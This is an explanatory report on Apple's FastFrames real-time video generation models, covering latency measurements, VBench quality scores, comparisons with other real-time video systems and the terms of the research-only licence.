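The time for one pass through the large DiT fell from 75.6 milliseconds to 20.3, a speed-up of 3.7 times. If the work had divided perfectly among eight GPUs, a pass would have taken 9.5 milliseconds, so more than half of the 20.3 milliseconds goes to communication and to work that doesn't divide evenly. The small DiT sped up by only 2.8 times because it has less work to divide.

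Using eight B200s for one video is inefficient if the aim is to produce as much video as possible. Together they generate about 22 latent frames per second. If each made its own video, they would generate about 51 in total, but every user would wait 158 milliseconds for a response instead of 45.

### The complete calculation for FastFrames-L

With the original method, a turn would take an estimated 415 milliseconds. This table adds Apple's changes one at a time, with all times in milliseconds:

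| Version | Two denoising passes | Cache update | Pixels | Whole turn | Saved by this change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, one B200 | 178.4 | 89.2 | 147 | 415 | – |
| With the pixel decoder | 178.4 | 89.2 | 1 | 269 | 146 |
| With the KV refinement network | 178.4 | 6 | 1 | 185 | 83 |
| With the faster DiT code | 151.2 | 6 | 1 | 158 | 27 |
| On eight B200s | 40.6 | 3 | 1 | 45 | 114 |

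Apple's team measured the last two totals, which match the sums of their parts. The first three totals are estimates from the measured parts. Apple's Hugging Face page has a section on latency profiling, so other developers with the same GPUs can check the times.

How much time each change saves depends partly on the order in which they are applied. If the faster code had come before the refinement network, it would have sped up three passes instead of two and saved 41 milliseconds, and the refinement network would have saved 70 milliseconds. In either order, the two small networks account for most of the improvement on a single GPU.

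On eight GPUs, FastFrames-L needs all these replacements to stay below 50 milliseconds. With the original VAE decoder and a full clean pass, the total would be 3 × 20.3 + 147 = 208 milliseconds, even with the optimised DiT. With the pixel decoder but without the refinement network, it would be 62 milliseconds, about 17 more than with both.

On one GPU, the two denoising passes alone take 151 milliseconds, so further work on the decoder or the cache update could hardly help. Dropping one pass would still leave a delay of about 83 milliseconds. Meeting the limit with both passes would require each to take at most 21.5 milliseconds, 3.5 times less than now.

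## November 2026: Speed and quality test results

Chou and colleagues timed and scored both FastFrames models alongside about a dozen other video generators. All models received the same prompts and random seeds, and ran on one B200 unless otherwise stated. They made video at about 480p, each in a frame size its developers support. Latency is the time an autoregressive model takes to complete one turn with a full KV cache, or a bidirectional model takes to generate a clip of its usual length.

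These are the results that matter most for FastFrames-L. The last three columns are scores on VBench, where higher is better:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | GPUs | Video frames per response | Latency (ms) | Total | Quality | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 14.3 | 1 | whole clip | 117,734 | 84.65 | 85.41 | 81.60 |
| MiniMax-H3 | 33.1 | 1 | whole clip | 38,454 | 84.43 | 85.17 | 81.47 |
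| Krea Realtime | 14.3 | 1 | 12 | 1,675 | 84.42 | 85.08 | 81.81 |
| Self Forcing | 1.3 | 1 | 12 | 717 | 84.10 | 84.84 | 81.13 |
| Causal Forcing++ | 1.3 | 1 | 4 | 272 | 84.11 | 85.09 | 80.20 |
| FastFrames-S | 1.3 | 1 | 4 | 36 | 84.23 | 85.30 | 79.92 |
| FastFrames-S | 1.3 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 84.23 | 85.30 | 79.92 |
| FastFrames-L | 14.3 | 1 | 4 | 158 | 84.44 | 85.48 | 80.29 |
| FastFrames-L | 14.3 | 8 | 4 | 45 | 84.44 | 85.48 | 80.29 |

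None of the other models meets the 50-millisecond limit. The fastest of them, Causal Forcing++, takes more than five times as long.

Wan2.2 and MiniMax-H3 are bidirectional and serve mainly as a reference for quality. MiniMax-H3 is a large open model that the Chinese company MiniMax released in July 2026. Wan2.2 needs almost two minutes to generate a clip. FastFrames-L on one GPU would generate a five-second clip in about 3.3 seconds (21 turns of 158 milliseconds each).

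The other models ran in the configurations their developers released, so the table compares finished systems. Some of the older models would probably be faster with the same engineering.

### How much faster than Krea?

Chou and colleagues describe FastFrames-L as 10.6 times faster than Krea Realtime, the fastest open autoregressive model of its size. NetEase repeated the figure as a difference in single-GPU speed. The figure comes from the time each model took for one turn on one B200, which was 1,675 milliseconds for Krea Realtime and 158 milliseconds for FastFrames-L.

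The two turns don't produce the same amount of video. A turn of Krea's model makes 12 video frames, and a turn of FastFrames-L makes four. Dividing by the number of frames gives a much smaller gap:

| Measure | Krea Realtime | FastFrames-L, one B200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per turn | 1,675 ms | 158 ms | 10.6 |
| Time per video frame | 140 ms | 39.5 ms | 3.5 |
| FPS | 7.2 | 25.3 | 3.5 |

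The smaller chunk accounts for a factor of three and faster generation for a factor of 3.5. The combined factor of 10.6 applies to users who want to steer the video, because a new instruction has to wait for a whole chunk, while users who only want the finished clip get the factor of 3.5.

Even the 3.5-fold speedup depends on Apple's timing of Krea's model, which is slower than Krea's own. At the 11 FPS that Millon reports, a turn takes 1.09 seconds, which would make FastFrames-L 6.9 times faster per turn and 2.3 times faster per video frame. Decoding may explain the difference between the two timings. According to *krea realtime 14b mlx*, the page for a converted version of the model, Krea uses the standard Wan2.1 VAE. At the speed Apple measured, that VAE takes 441 milliseconds to decode a chunk of three latent frames. If Krea's 11 FPS doesn't include decoding, a full turn would take about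 1.53 seconds, which is close to Apple's figure. Apple may also have run the model with a longer cache than the three latent frames Krea settled on. Neither company gives a breakdown that would explain the difference.

Measuring speed in video frames per second also changes the ranking of the small models. Self Forcing takes 717 milliseconds per turn but makes 12 frames in that time, or 16.7 FPS. Causal Forcing++ responds 2.6 times sooner but generates video slightly more slowly, at 14.7 FPS. The claim that FastFrames-S is 7.6 times faster than Causal Forcing++ doesn't need adjusting for frame count, because both models make one latent frame per turn.

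### Higher resolution and older GPUs

Apple also timed the parts of each model at 720p and on H100s. The H100 figures below are sums of those parts, with two denoising passes, one cache update and one use of the pixel decoder. All times are in milliseconds per turn:

| Model | B200, 480p | B200, 720p | H100, 480p | H100, 720p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastFrames-L, eight GPUs | 45 | 116 | 66 | 147 |
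| FastFrames-S, one GPU | 36 | 127 | 54 | 212 |

At 720p, FastFrames-L misses the limit by a wide margin, even on eight B200s. It responds 8.6 times per second and generates about 34 FPS, so the video would still play smoothly.

Nearly all the extra time goes to the DiT. A latent frame at 1280 × 720 pixels has 3,600 tokens, 2.3 times as many as at 480p. If the cache still holds 21 latent frames, attention compares each token with 2.3 times as many keys, so the total number of comparisons grows 5.3-fold. Other work in the DiT grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. The measured times grow at a rate between these two. A pass through the large DiT on eight GPUs takes 2.7 times as long as at 480p, and a pass through the small one on a single GPU takes 3.7 times as long.

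Neither model meets the limit on H100s in these configurations, although FastFrames-S comes close. Chou and colleagues describe the H100 as 25 to 50% slower, which fits three of the four cases. The exception is FastFrames-S at 720p, which is 67% slower.

Apple gives no single-GPU times for FastFrames-L at 720p or on an H100. It also publishes no quality scores at 720p, so the 116-millisecond time doesn't indicate how good the larger picture would look.

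### How VBench arrives at a score

VBench divides the quality of a video into 16 dimensions and uses a separate program to score each. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on faster attention for video models, lists them. Seven make up the Quality score:

- consistency of the subject
- consistency of the background
- flicker
- smoothness of motion
- dynamic degree, or the amount of movement
- aesthetic quality
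- imaging quality

The other nine make up the Semantic score, which measures how well the video matches the prompt. They cover object type, several objects together, human actions, colour, spatial relationships, scene, visual style, style of movement and overall consistency with the text.

The programs are mostly ordinary image-analysis networks. An object detector checks whether the requested objects appear. The benchmark measures motion with optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves between frames. It measures consistency by comparing features that a network extracts from the frames.

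Because the raw scores have different scales, VBench first converts them to a common one. *WorldJen* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark, gives the conversion as

converted score = (raw score − min) / (max − min)

where min and max are fixed reference values for the dimension. With a reference range of 0.2 to 1.0, for instance, a raw score of 0.96 becomes 0.95. VBench then averages the dimensions in each group and combines the two groups:

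Total = (4 · Quality + Semantic) / 5

A total of 84 is therefore a position on a scale whose ends the benchmark's developers chose, not the percentage of videos that were good. Because of the weights, one more point on a single quality dimension raises the total by roughly 0.1, while one more point on a semantic dimension raises it by about 0.02.

For a full run, the *NOVA* team used 946 prompts with five random seeds each, or 4,730 videos per model. Chou and colleagues don't state how many videos they made.

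VBench's developers checked its scores against human judgement, using a procedure described in *VBench++* (2024), a later and longer paper on the benchmark. Four models each made a video for the same prompt, and people compared all six pairs in the set, with five sets for each prompt. The annotators had to consider only one dimension at a time. The developers then calculated each model's share of wins, counting a tie as half a win, once from the human choices and once from VBench's scores. *VBench* (2023) reports that the two shares matched closely in every dimension.

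That is good evidence that the programs measure roughly what they should, at least for the models of 2023. But the test examined each dimension separately, so it didn't check whether people would weight quality four times as heavily as semantics. And a correlation across four models shows that the benchmark can rank clearly different systems, but not that it can separate two systems a fraction of a point apart.

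### A tie with Krea that depends on the weights

FastFrames-L and Krea Realtime have nearly the same total score, 84.44 and 84.42, and Chou and colleagues conclude that FastFrames-L matches the older model. FastFrames-L leads by 0.40 points on Quality and trails by 1.52 on Semantic. It comes out ahead because the total gives Quality four times the weight of Semantic, slightly more than the 3.8 times at which the models would tie. With equal weights, Krea Realtime would lead by 0.56 points.

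The Semantic score arguably deserves more attention. *DisCa* (2026), another paper on faster video generation, compares two models whose Quality scores differed by only 0.9%, although one produced obviously malformed pictures and the other did not. *DisCa* therefore uses the Semantic score as its main measure and the other two scores for reference. FastFrames-L has a lower Semantic score than Krea Realtime, Wan2.2, MiniMax-H3 and even Self Forcing, which has less than a tenth as many parameters.

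The three models in the table that use two denoising steps and single-frame chunks all score close to 80 on Semantic, whatever their size. Krea Realtime and Self Forcing, with four steps and three latent frames per chunk, score above 81. Chunk size probably doesn't explain the gap on its own, since it made almost no difference to agreement with the prompt in tests by Zheng and colleagues. The lower step count may contribute, as may something in the Causal Forcing++ recipe, which all three models come from and which had already produced weaker instruction following than Causal Forcing.

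The prompts could also have affected the comparison. Millon writes that Krea's model works best with long, detailed descriptions and tends to make static videos from simple ones. Chou and colleagues gave every model the same prompts, but they don't say whether these were short or expanded versions.

### Is FastFrames-L better than FastFrames-S?

Chou and colleagues write in their abstract that the large model "yields significantly better visual quality and realism". It scores 0.21 points higher than FastFrames-S on VBench overall, with 0.18 more on Quality and 0.37 more on Semantic.

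The same abstract describes FastFrames-S as "matching" Causal Forcing++, although FastFrames-S scores 0.21 higher on Quality. This is inconsistent with calling a smaller gap of 0.18 a significant improvement. FastFrames-L scores as far below Wan2.2 as it does above FastFrames-S.

VBench totals for the same model can vary for reasons unrelated to the model. For Self Forcing, its developers reported 84.31, the Causal Forcing team 83.74 and Apple's team 84.10. That spread of 0.57 is nearly three times the gap between the two FastFrames models. Apple's comparison should be more reliable than one between laboratories because it used the same prompts and seeds throughout. But Chou and colleagues give no margin of error and no scores for the separate dimensions, and a change of about two points in a single quality dimension would account for the whole gap.

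An experiment in *FIRM-Video* (2026) shows how much the total score can change when the generator stays the same. The 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1 made eight videos per prompt, and several automatic judges chose among them. The videos picked by the paper's own judge scored 0.66 points higher in total than those picked by the next best judge. With two other generators, the differences were 0.27 and 1.01 points. These figures do not estimate random error, because deliberate selection changes a score more than chance does, but they show that 0.21 points is less than the difference between two selections from one small model's output.

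*WorldJen* identifies a more basic problem with VBench, which is that some of its dimensions can no longer distinguish good models from very good ones. The paper compares a ranking based on human choices with VBench scores for videos that six models made from 50 prompts. On most dimensions, the models were less than three percentage points apart. Scores for subject consistency, background consistency and smooth motion were all near 0.97 to 0.99, close to the maximum, and the paper reports the same compression in modern generators generally. These dimensions were useful when videos often became incoherent after a second or two.

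Another study, *Knowledge-Intensive Video Generation* (2026), found poor agreement with human preferences, though it used VBench for a purpose it wasn't built for. The study asked people which of two videos was more factual and which was more helpful, then checked how often VBench-Long, the version for longer videos, favoured the same one. The best dimension agreed with people 56.5% of the time on factual accuracy and 52.8% on helpfulness, where guessing would give 50%. Imaging quality and smoothness of motion were below 40%. A video can be sharp and smooth and still show the wrong procedure, so this result has little bearing on realism, but it is a reason not to treat the score as a general measure of which video people would want.

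All this makes the numbers weaker evidence for Apple's claim, but not evidence against it. If obvious malformation can change the Quality score by only 0.9%, a clearly visible improvement could amount to only 0.18 points.

Some improvements would hardly affect the scores. None of the 16 dimensions tests whether lettering is legible. They also don't measure variety, so a model loses no points for turning different random numbers into similar videos, a known weakness of DMD. *VBench-2.0* (2025), the benchmark's successor, puts more weight on whether a video is faithful to the world it depicts, with dimensions for mechanics, materials and human anatomy. Its developers checked it against human preferences in the same way as the original. Apple's published scores come from the original version.

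### Lettering, a violinist and a llama

The sample videos support the claim more than the scores do. Apple's project page has 22 sets of text-to-video comparisons, and the paper shows still frames from four of its own examples. Chou and colleagues find that the 14-billion-parameter models as a group, including Krea's, produce more realistic light and shadow, an origami dragon that looks more like folded paper, and more legible text. They find FastFrames-L and Krea Realtime comparable in realism, composition and lettering.

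Journalists at the Chinese technology site Zhidx also looked through the project page, and NetEase carried their assessment on the day of the release. They compared FastFrames-S and FastFrames-L on several prompts:

- **Lettering.** The camera descends towards a black beach, where the foam forms the words "STAY CURIOUS" and has to keep them readable as the water moves. FastFrames-S produced garbled letters. FastFrames-L spelled the words correctly, with better light and composition.
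- **The violinist.** In the small model's video, the bow is clearly off the strings, and the girl's face deforms as the bow passes back and forth. The large model kept both the face and the playing more stable.
- **The llama.** The prompt asks for a llama in colourful pyjamas dancing on a stage. FastFrames-S stood the animal on two legs like a person, and it waved its front limbs and swayed. FastFrames-L kept it on all fours, with clearer fur and fabric, but it mostly lifted its front legs and stepped on the spot.
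- **The café.** A woman stirs her coffee, looks out of the window and smiles. Both models followed the prompt, but the journalists found the hair and the light more natural in the large model's version.

The lettering and the violin are the most convincing cases because their faults, such as a bow that misses the strings, are specific and anyone can check them. The llama is harder to judge. The large model drew it better, but the small model made it dance better, so a viewer who cared mainly about the instruction to dance could reasonably prefer the small model's video.

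These examples make it likely that FastFrames-L is visibly better than FastFrames-S, at least with fine detail, text and faces. They aren't enough to tell how often it is better, because Apple chose the prompts and the videos, and the journalists knew which model had made each clip. There is less evidence for the comparison with Krea Realtime, since only Apple's own researchers have published a judgement of those samples.

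### No test with human raters yet

Chou and colleagues report no study in which people chose between videos without knowing their source. Self Forcing and Causal Forcing both report tests with people. No independent test of either FastFrames model appears to exist so far.

Public rankings are another option. *MAGI-2* (2026), Sand AI's announcement of a 480-billion-parameter video model six days after Apple's release, gives results from the Video Arena. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the Arena and converts human preferences into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. MAGI-2 scored an average of 1150.3 over four tasks, 151.8 points more than its August preview. Under the usual Elo formula, that gap means people would prefer the newer model's video in about 71% of comparisons, which is far easier to interpret than a fifth of a point on VBench.

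Apple includes instructions for the VBench evaluation on the model's Hugging Face page, so other developers can repeat the automatic scoring. They could also run a small human test, since about 200 independent comparisons would usually be enough to detect a 60% preference for one model's videos.

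## November 2026: Whether the response is fast enough for live control

On eight B200s, FastFrames-L completes a turn in 45 milliseconds, just inside Apple's limit of 50. This is only partial evidence that the model is fast enough for live control of video. The limit comes from experiments with pens, touchscreens and mice, and the measurement covers only the model, which leaves out some of the delay a user would feel.

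### Where the 50-millisecond limit comes from

Chou and colleagues base the limit on three studies. Annett and colleagues studied writing with a digital pen in 2014, Deber and colleagues studied touch in 2015, and Forch and colleagues studied the mouse in 2017. Chou and colleagues also cite a 1968 paper by Robert Miller for the general point that people need quick responses from a computer. They don't break their range of 50 to 60 milliseconds down by device or task.

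The shortest delay people notice probably depends a good deal on the device. Deber's study compared direct touch, in which a finger moves something on the screen itself, with indirect touch, in which it moves on a separate surface such as a trackpad. If a finger drags an object across a screen at 20 centimetres per second with a delay of 50 milliseconds, the object trails the finger by a centimetre, and the user can see the gap. With a trackpad, the finger and the object are in different places, so the user has to judge the delay from timing alone. People who drag objects directly can therefore probably notice delays well below 50 milliseconds, and an app that let them drag things around inside a generated video would need a stricter limit than Apple's.

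For a game played with a keyboard, the limit may be stricter than necessary. A player who turns the camera with a key can't judge the delay by comparing the image with a finger on the screen, and the first frame of a slow turn looks almost the same as the frame before it. At Wan2.1's usual 16 FPS, each frame also stays on the screen for 62.5 milliseconds, which is longer than the limit. And the limit is a detection threshold, so people may notice a delay well before it is long enough to spoil a game.

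Other researchers use looser limits. *Rethinking Video Autoencoders for Interactive World Models* (Ramanana Rahary, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at the French AI lab Kyutai on world models, which predict how a scene will respond to actions. It cites a 2009 study by Shimada and colleagues for the finding that people notice a lag in seeing their own movements when it exceeds about 230 milliseconds. It also cites Miller's 1968 paper and a 2006 article on online games for the claim that interaction feels immediate when the delay is below 100 milliseconds.

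Kyutai and Apple published within a month of each other, and whether FastFrames-L is fast enough depends on which limit is used. It takes 158 milliseconds on one B200, which is too slow by Apple's standard and by the 100-millisecond standard, but would meet a 230-millisecond limit if nothing else added to the delay.

### What the user would wait for

Chou and colleagues time only the model's computation. A real system also needs time to read the keyboard and refresh the screen. If the GPUs are in a data centre, the input and the video have to cross a network too.

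The timing of the input adds a larger delay, because an instruction that arrives after a turn has started has to wait for the next one. If FastFrames-L ran one turn after another on eight B200s, an instruction that arrived just before a turn would take effect in 45 milliseconds, and one that arrived just after the start would take almost 90. The average would be about 68 milliseconds, already above the limit.

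Those figures are for a program that shows the four new frames as fast as the model makes them, at 89 FPS. At that speed, a scene meant for 16 FPS would run 5.6 times too fast, and a walking person would appear to sprint. At 16 FPS, four frames last 250 milliseconds. The model needs only 45 milliseconds to make the next four, so it is idle most of the time while the display catches up.

To keep the delay short, the program should start each turn as late as possible, 45 milliseconds before the current frames run out. An instruction that arrives just before a turn starts takes effect after about 45 milliseconds, while one that arrives just after takes about 295, because it has to wait another 250 for the next turn.

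The table gives the delay, in milliseconds, from an instruction to the first frame that can show its effect. These are calculations from Apple's timings, not measurements. They assume that instructions arrive at random moments, and they exclude delays from the keyboard, screen and network.

| GPUs | Playback | Shortest | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight B200s | As fast as possible (89 FPS) | 45 | 68 | 90 |
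| Eight B200s | 16 FPS | 45 | 170 | 295 |
| One B200 | As fast as possible (25 FPS) | 158 | 237 | 316 |
| One B200 | 16 FPS | 158 | 283 | 408 |

At 16 FPS, waiting for playback adds an average of 125 milliseconds, nearly three times as long as the computation on eight GPUs. Using eight GPUs instead of one therefore makes the average response only 1.7 times faster, although the computation is 3.5 times faster. With eight GPUs, about 74% of instructions would take effect within Kyutai's 230 milliseconds, compared with 29% on one. Keeping finished frames in reserve to prevent stuttering would add another 250 milliseconds for every latent frame.

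Ramanana Rahary and colleagues include this wait in their own definition of latency:

latency = τ / f + t_gen + t_dec

τ is the number of video frames in a latent frame, f is the playback rate, and t_gen and t_dec are the times to generate and decode the latent frame. For FastFrames-L on eight B200s, τ / f is 4/16 of a second, or 250 milliseconds, and the other two terms add about 45 milliseconds. The total of 295 milliseconds is the longest delay in the table for that setup. A faster model can't shorten τ / f. With τ = 4, playback would have to reach 80 FPS to bring that term down to 50 milliseconds.

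### Two ways to shorten the wait

One way to shorten the delay is to raise the frame rate. On eight B200s, FastFrames-L generates frames fast enough for 60 FPS, a common rate for games. Four frames would then last 67 milliseconds, and the delay would range from 45 to 112 milliseconds, with an average of 78. But the model would need training on 60 FPS video to learn how far things move between frames, and its cache would cover only about 1.4 seconds, down from about five at 16 FPS.

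The other remedy is to put fewer video frames into each latent frame. FastFrames-L inherited its group of four from the VAE of a text-to-video model. Ramanana Rahary and colleagues question whether such a VAE is a good choice for live control, since it wasn't designed for a user waiting for a response. They built a family of seven replacements, called CADRE, which compress space and time by different amounts. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter world model on each, in four settings: robot arms, human hands, driving and indoor scenes with a moving camera.

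With a still camera, one latent frame could span eight video frames without reducing quality, because little changed from one frame to the next. With a moving camera, long latent frames made the motion worse and raised FVD, a measure of how far generated videos as a group are from real ones, by up to 64% compared with two-frame latents. In all four settings, long latent frames also left visible jumps between groups of frames.

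For a driving simulator or a first-person game, using two video frames per latent frame could therefore improve both response time and picture quality. At 16 FPS, the longest wait for playback would fall from 250 milliseconds to 125. Kyutai's models were much smaller than FastFrames-L and each learned only one kind of scene, so the gain in quality might not carry over. Apple also couldn't make this change just by training another pixel decoder, because the 14-billion-parameter DiT learned to generate latent frames that each represent four video frames.

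### Adding control to other models

FastFrames-L has no camera or action control, so these delays don't correspond to anything a user can do with the released model. In principle, a program could change the text prompt while the video runs, as Krea's model allows. Apple's timing doesn't cover this case because the optimised code processes the prompt once and stores the result. Chou and colleagues report no test with a changing prompt.

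To demonstrate live control, Apple's researchers applied the same methods to existing models that already had it. The LingBot models, with 1.3 billion and 14 billion parameters, have camera control. RealWonder, with 1.3 billion, responds to physical actions. They used the published weights and trained a new pixel decoder and KV refinement network for each model. As with FastFrames, the training targets came from the original models, so the researchers didn't need a large dataset.

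The table compares the official programs with Apple's versions at 480p. The last column gives the time on eight B200s, with the two FastFrames models for comparison:

| Model | Denoising steps | Latent frames per turn | Official version (ms) | Apple's version (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot 1.3B | 4 | 4 | 842 | 52 |
| RealWonder 1.3B | 3 | 3 | 1,141 | 51 |
| LingBot 14B | 4 | 4 | 1,373 | 233 |
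| FastFrames-S | 2 | 1 | – | 14 |
| FastFrames-L | 2 | 1 | – | 45 |

The speed-ups are 16-fold for the small LingBot, 22-fold for RealWonder and 5.9-fold for the large LingBot. Some of the gain comes from extra hardware. The official small LingBot was fastest on two GPUs, and RealWonder's official time is for one GPU.

Chou and colleagues write that the two small models "approximately reach" the 50-millisecond target, which is fair for 51 and 52 milliseconds. The large LingBot, which has 14 billion parameters and is the closest relative of FastFrames-L with live control, takes nearly five times the target. No controllable model in the table is below 50 milliseconds.

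FastFrames responds faster mainly because it does less denoising in each turn. LingBot passes four latent frames through the DiT four times, for a total of 16 frame-passes, while FastFrames needs only two. RealWonder needs nine but takes about as long as the small LingBot, because its action signals need more processing.

Camera control also adds work for the DiT, and how much depends on where the model receives the camera's position. One method adds tokens for the position, which lengthens the sequence and slows attention in every block. Chou and colleagues suggest adding the position to the numbers that describe each existing token instead, which keeps the sequence the same length. They would have to train a model that way from the start, and they list control without extra latency as future work. Another option is to distil LingBot and RealWonder to fewer steps and smaller chunks, following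 the FastFrames-L recipe, if the models can still follow their controls afterwards.

The larger chunks also increase the delay from playback. If each of LingBot's latent frames stands for four video frames, as in Wan2.1, a turn produces 16 frames, or one second of video at 16 FPS. By the same calculation as before, the average delay would fall from about 1,340 milliseconds with the official version to 550 with Apple's, a 2.4-fold improvement, compared with 16-fold for computing time alone.

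Apple's project page has a side-by-side video of the two versions. Chou and colleagues describe a noticeable lag in the original models and a fluid response in their own, but they don't state a playback rate, so it's unclear how much of the speed-up a user would feel. Developers with suitable hardware can test this themselves, because Apple released the faster small LingBot with the FastFrames models and included instructions for an interactive demo.

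LingBot's developers, a team called Robbyant, advertise a much higher speed than Apple measured. *LingBot-World 2.0* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, reports that they have a version that streams 720p video at 60 FPS. If the large LingBot makes 16 frames per turn, Apple's 1,373 milliseconds correspond to about 12 FPS, at a lower resolution. The two figures may well refer to different models, because the post describes a separate real-time version, distilled from the main one, and reports that Robbyant released the weights of a single 14-billion-parameter model in July. Even at 60 FPS, 16 frames last 267 milliseconds, so an instruction that arrives just after a turn starts would wait about that long for the next one.

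A quick response is also of little use if the model turns the camera the wrong way. Chou and colleagues publish times for LingBot and RealWonder but no scores for picture quality or accuracy of control. Kyutai's team measured accuracy of control by having a separate network work out the user's actions from the generated video alone. They divided the network's accuracy by its accuracy on real video, so a score of 1 means the actions are as easy to recognise as in real footage. Their world model scored 0.04 on indoor scenes when it used the VAE from LTX-2, a text-to-video model. A similar test would show whether Apple's replacement networks make control less accurate.

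### Other real-time systems of 2026

Chou and colleagues write that, as far as they know, FastFrames is the first family of autoregressive video diffusion models with an end-to-end latency of 50 milliseconds or less. Several companies had already announced real-time video, and one had published a figure that looks better than Apple's.

That figure belongs to Runway Characters, a product that turns a single picture into an animated character that users can speak with. Runway (2026) gives its speed as "an effective 37 milliseconds of model time per frame". Each turn needs 151 milliseconds of denoising and produces four video frames, which works out to just under 38 milliseconds per frame. By the same method, FastFrames-L would take 11 milliseconds per frame on eight B200s.

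The 37 milliseconds also don't include the VAE decoder, which takes another 119 milliseconds per turn. Runway runs the decoder on a separate device while the DiT works on the next four frames, the kind of pipeline Apple's team objected to. Each frame still takes 270 milliseconds to go through both stages. Runway puts its complete video pipeline at 567 milliseconds and the software that handles the conversation at 1,185, so the character begins to respond about 1.75 seconds after the user stops speaking. The network adds roughly 0.4 seconds.

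Runway's response time is well over Apple's limit, but its system does a harder job. The model has 57 billion parameters and produces HD video at 24 FPS. Runway has reduced the hardware it needs from eight H100s to four, according to gen-ai.news' *Real-Time Video at Batch Size One* (2026). A pause before a spoken answer is also less disturbing than a pause after turning a steering wheel. The conversation software causes two-thirds of Runway's delay, so a faster video model would help only a little.

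Runway came closer to Apple's target in a demonstration at an Nvidia conference in March. PetaPixel's *This AI Model Creates Video in Real Time* (2026) reported on HD video that followed typed prompts almost immediately. *Runway and Nvidia Demo Real-Time AI Video Generation Under 100ms* puts the time to the first frame at less than 100 milliseconds on Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin hardware. This is an actual delay rather than an average per frame, but it was measured at the start of a video, whereas Apple timed turns with a full cache. The figure is also only an upper bound, so it doesn't show whether the delay was below 50 milliseconds.

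Two later Runway systems accept continuous input. *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes a simulated world with sound, generated in 720p at 24 FPS, that users steer with text and camera movements. *Introducing Solaris* (2026) describes a model that draws the windows and buttons of a computer program frame by frame as someone uses them. The summary in Runway's *Research Papers* says Solaris runs at "interactive speeds", but neither that phrase nor a frame rate specifies latency. Solaris would be an especially demanding test because its users move a mouse, as in one of the studies behind Apple's limit.

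World Labs, a company that builds models of 3D scenes, opened a public demo two weeks before Apple's release. In World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026), users move a camera through a generated scene in their browser, while GPUs in the cloud send up to 15 frames per second. World Labs doesn't report the latency. If the model finishes each frame before starting the next, a frame takes about 67 milliseconds at that rate, which is over Apple's limit even without network delay.

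But Frameboy generates frames one at a time, so an instruction never has to wait for a group of four to finish playing. Under the same assumptions as for FastFrames-L, its average delay would be about 100 milliseconds plus network delay, compared with 170 for FastFrames-L on eight B200s at 16 FPS. Frameboy could therefore feel more responsive despite its lower frame rate and slower computation.

Kyutai's results are the hardest to compare with Apple's. Ramanana Rahary and colleagues report world models that run at 20 FPS and respond in less than 230 milliseconds on a single H100. That response time includes the wait for playback, which is 100 milliseconds at two frames per turn. The computation can take at most another 100 milliseconds per turn without falling behind 20 FPS.

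Some CADRE models are faster, at 29 to 58 FPS, but frame rate alone doesn't show whether the computation met Apple's limit. At 58 FPS, a turn takes 34 milliseconds if it produces two frames and 138 if it produces eight. CADRE's pictures, at 512 × 288 pixels, are also less than half the size of Apple's.

Together, the published figures look like this:

| System | Video frames per turn | Computing time per video frame | Published delay |
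|---|---|---|---|
| FastFrames-L, eight B200s | 4 | 11 ms | 45 ms, without the wait for playback |
| FastFrames-L, one B200 | 4 | 40 ms | 158 ms, without the wait for playback |
| Runway Characters | 4 | 38 ms, without decoding | 567 ms for the video pipeline |
| Frameboy | 1 | about 67 ms, if frames don't overlap | none |
| CADRE at 20 FPS, one H100 | 2 | at most 50 ms | under 230 ms, with the wait for playback |

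Apple's claim to be first is strongest for models that can generate video of almost anything from a text prompt. The fastest rival in Apple's tests took 272 milliseconds, and none of the commercial systems has a published latency below 50 milliseconds. The claim is weaker for models that learn a single game or setting. Ramanana Rahary and colleagues cite earlier models of this type that streamed in real time, including a 2024 model of Atari games. A model that generates frames one at a time at 20 FPS or more takes at most 50 milliseconds per frame, so a narrow model could have met Apple's limit well before FastFrames, with a player controlling it.

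## Since 18 November 2026: Licence, hardware and use of the released model

Other developers can check many of Apple's results because Apple released the code behind them along with the models. The weights of FastFrames-L, FastFrames-S and the faster version of the 1.3-billion-parameter LingBot, which has camera control, are on Hugging Face. The code generates video from text, times the parts of a turn, runs VBench and starts the interactive LingBot demo. It also includes training programs for both FastFrames models.

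Apple's list of released models doesn't include the faster versions of either RealWonder or the 14-billion-parameter LingBot. Anyone who wants to test the results for those versions would have to train a new pixel decoder and KV refinement network around the original weights.

The first stage of decoder training is the easiest to repeat with enough GPU time, because it needs only a public file of prompts and the existing models. The adversarial stage needs real videos, and Chou and colleagues used an internal collection. Outsiders would have to find their own videos, so their decoder's output could look slightly different from Apple's even if they followed the method exactly.

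### Research use only

Apple released the weights under its Apple Machine Learning Research Model licence, which Hugging Face lists as "apple-amlr". Apple uses the same licence for other research models, including *LensVLM-9B*, a 2026 model for images and text. The terms below come from the 2025 copy that Apple published with AIM, an earlier family of vision models. Details could differ in the copy for FastFrames-L.

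Apple lets people use, copy, modify and share the model free of charge, but only for "non-commercial scientific research and academic development activities". The definition depends on the purpose of the work, so it doesn't automatically exclude companies. A university group could fine-tune FastFrames-L for a study, and a company's researchers could probably measure the model's latency if their only aim was to advance scientific knowledge. A game studio couldn't use it to prototype a game, because Apple rules out product development as well as finished products. Read strictly, the licence also excludes hobbyists who make videos for fun, since that isn't research.

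The limit to research use also applies to derivatives, which include fine-tuned versions and versions with a changed architecture. A version with compressed weights, or one adapted to a different kind of chip, would probably count too. It is less clear whether a new model trained only on videos from FastFrames-L would be a derivative, but generating those videos is itself a use of Apple's model, so it would have to be for research. A developer who shares a derivative must include Apple's licence and an attribution notice, label the model as a derivative and disclose the changes.

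Apple doesn't claim ownership of the model's outputs, and the licence has no separate rules for selling or publishing them. It mentions outputs only to disclaim any warranty and to make the user responsible for deciding whether they are suitable. Making commercial video, such as a clip for an advertisement, would still be prohibited as a commercial use of the model.

Apple can end the agreement at any time if a user breaks the terms, and the user then has to delete the model and every derivative. The licence is also "revocable", which could mean that Apple may withdraw it from users who have followed the terms, although the termination clause lists a breach as the only reason. A research group planning to build on FastFrames-L for years would have to accept that uncertainty.

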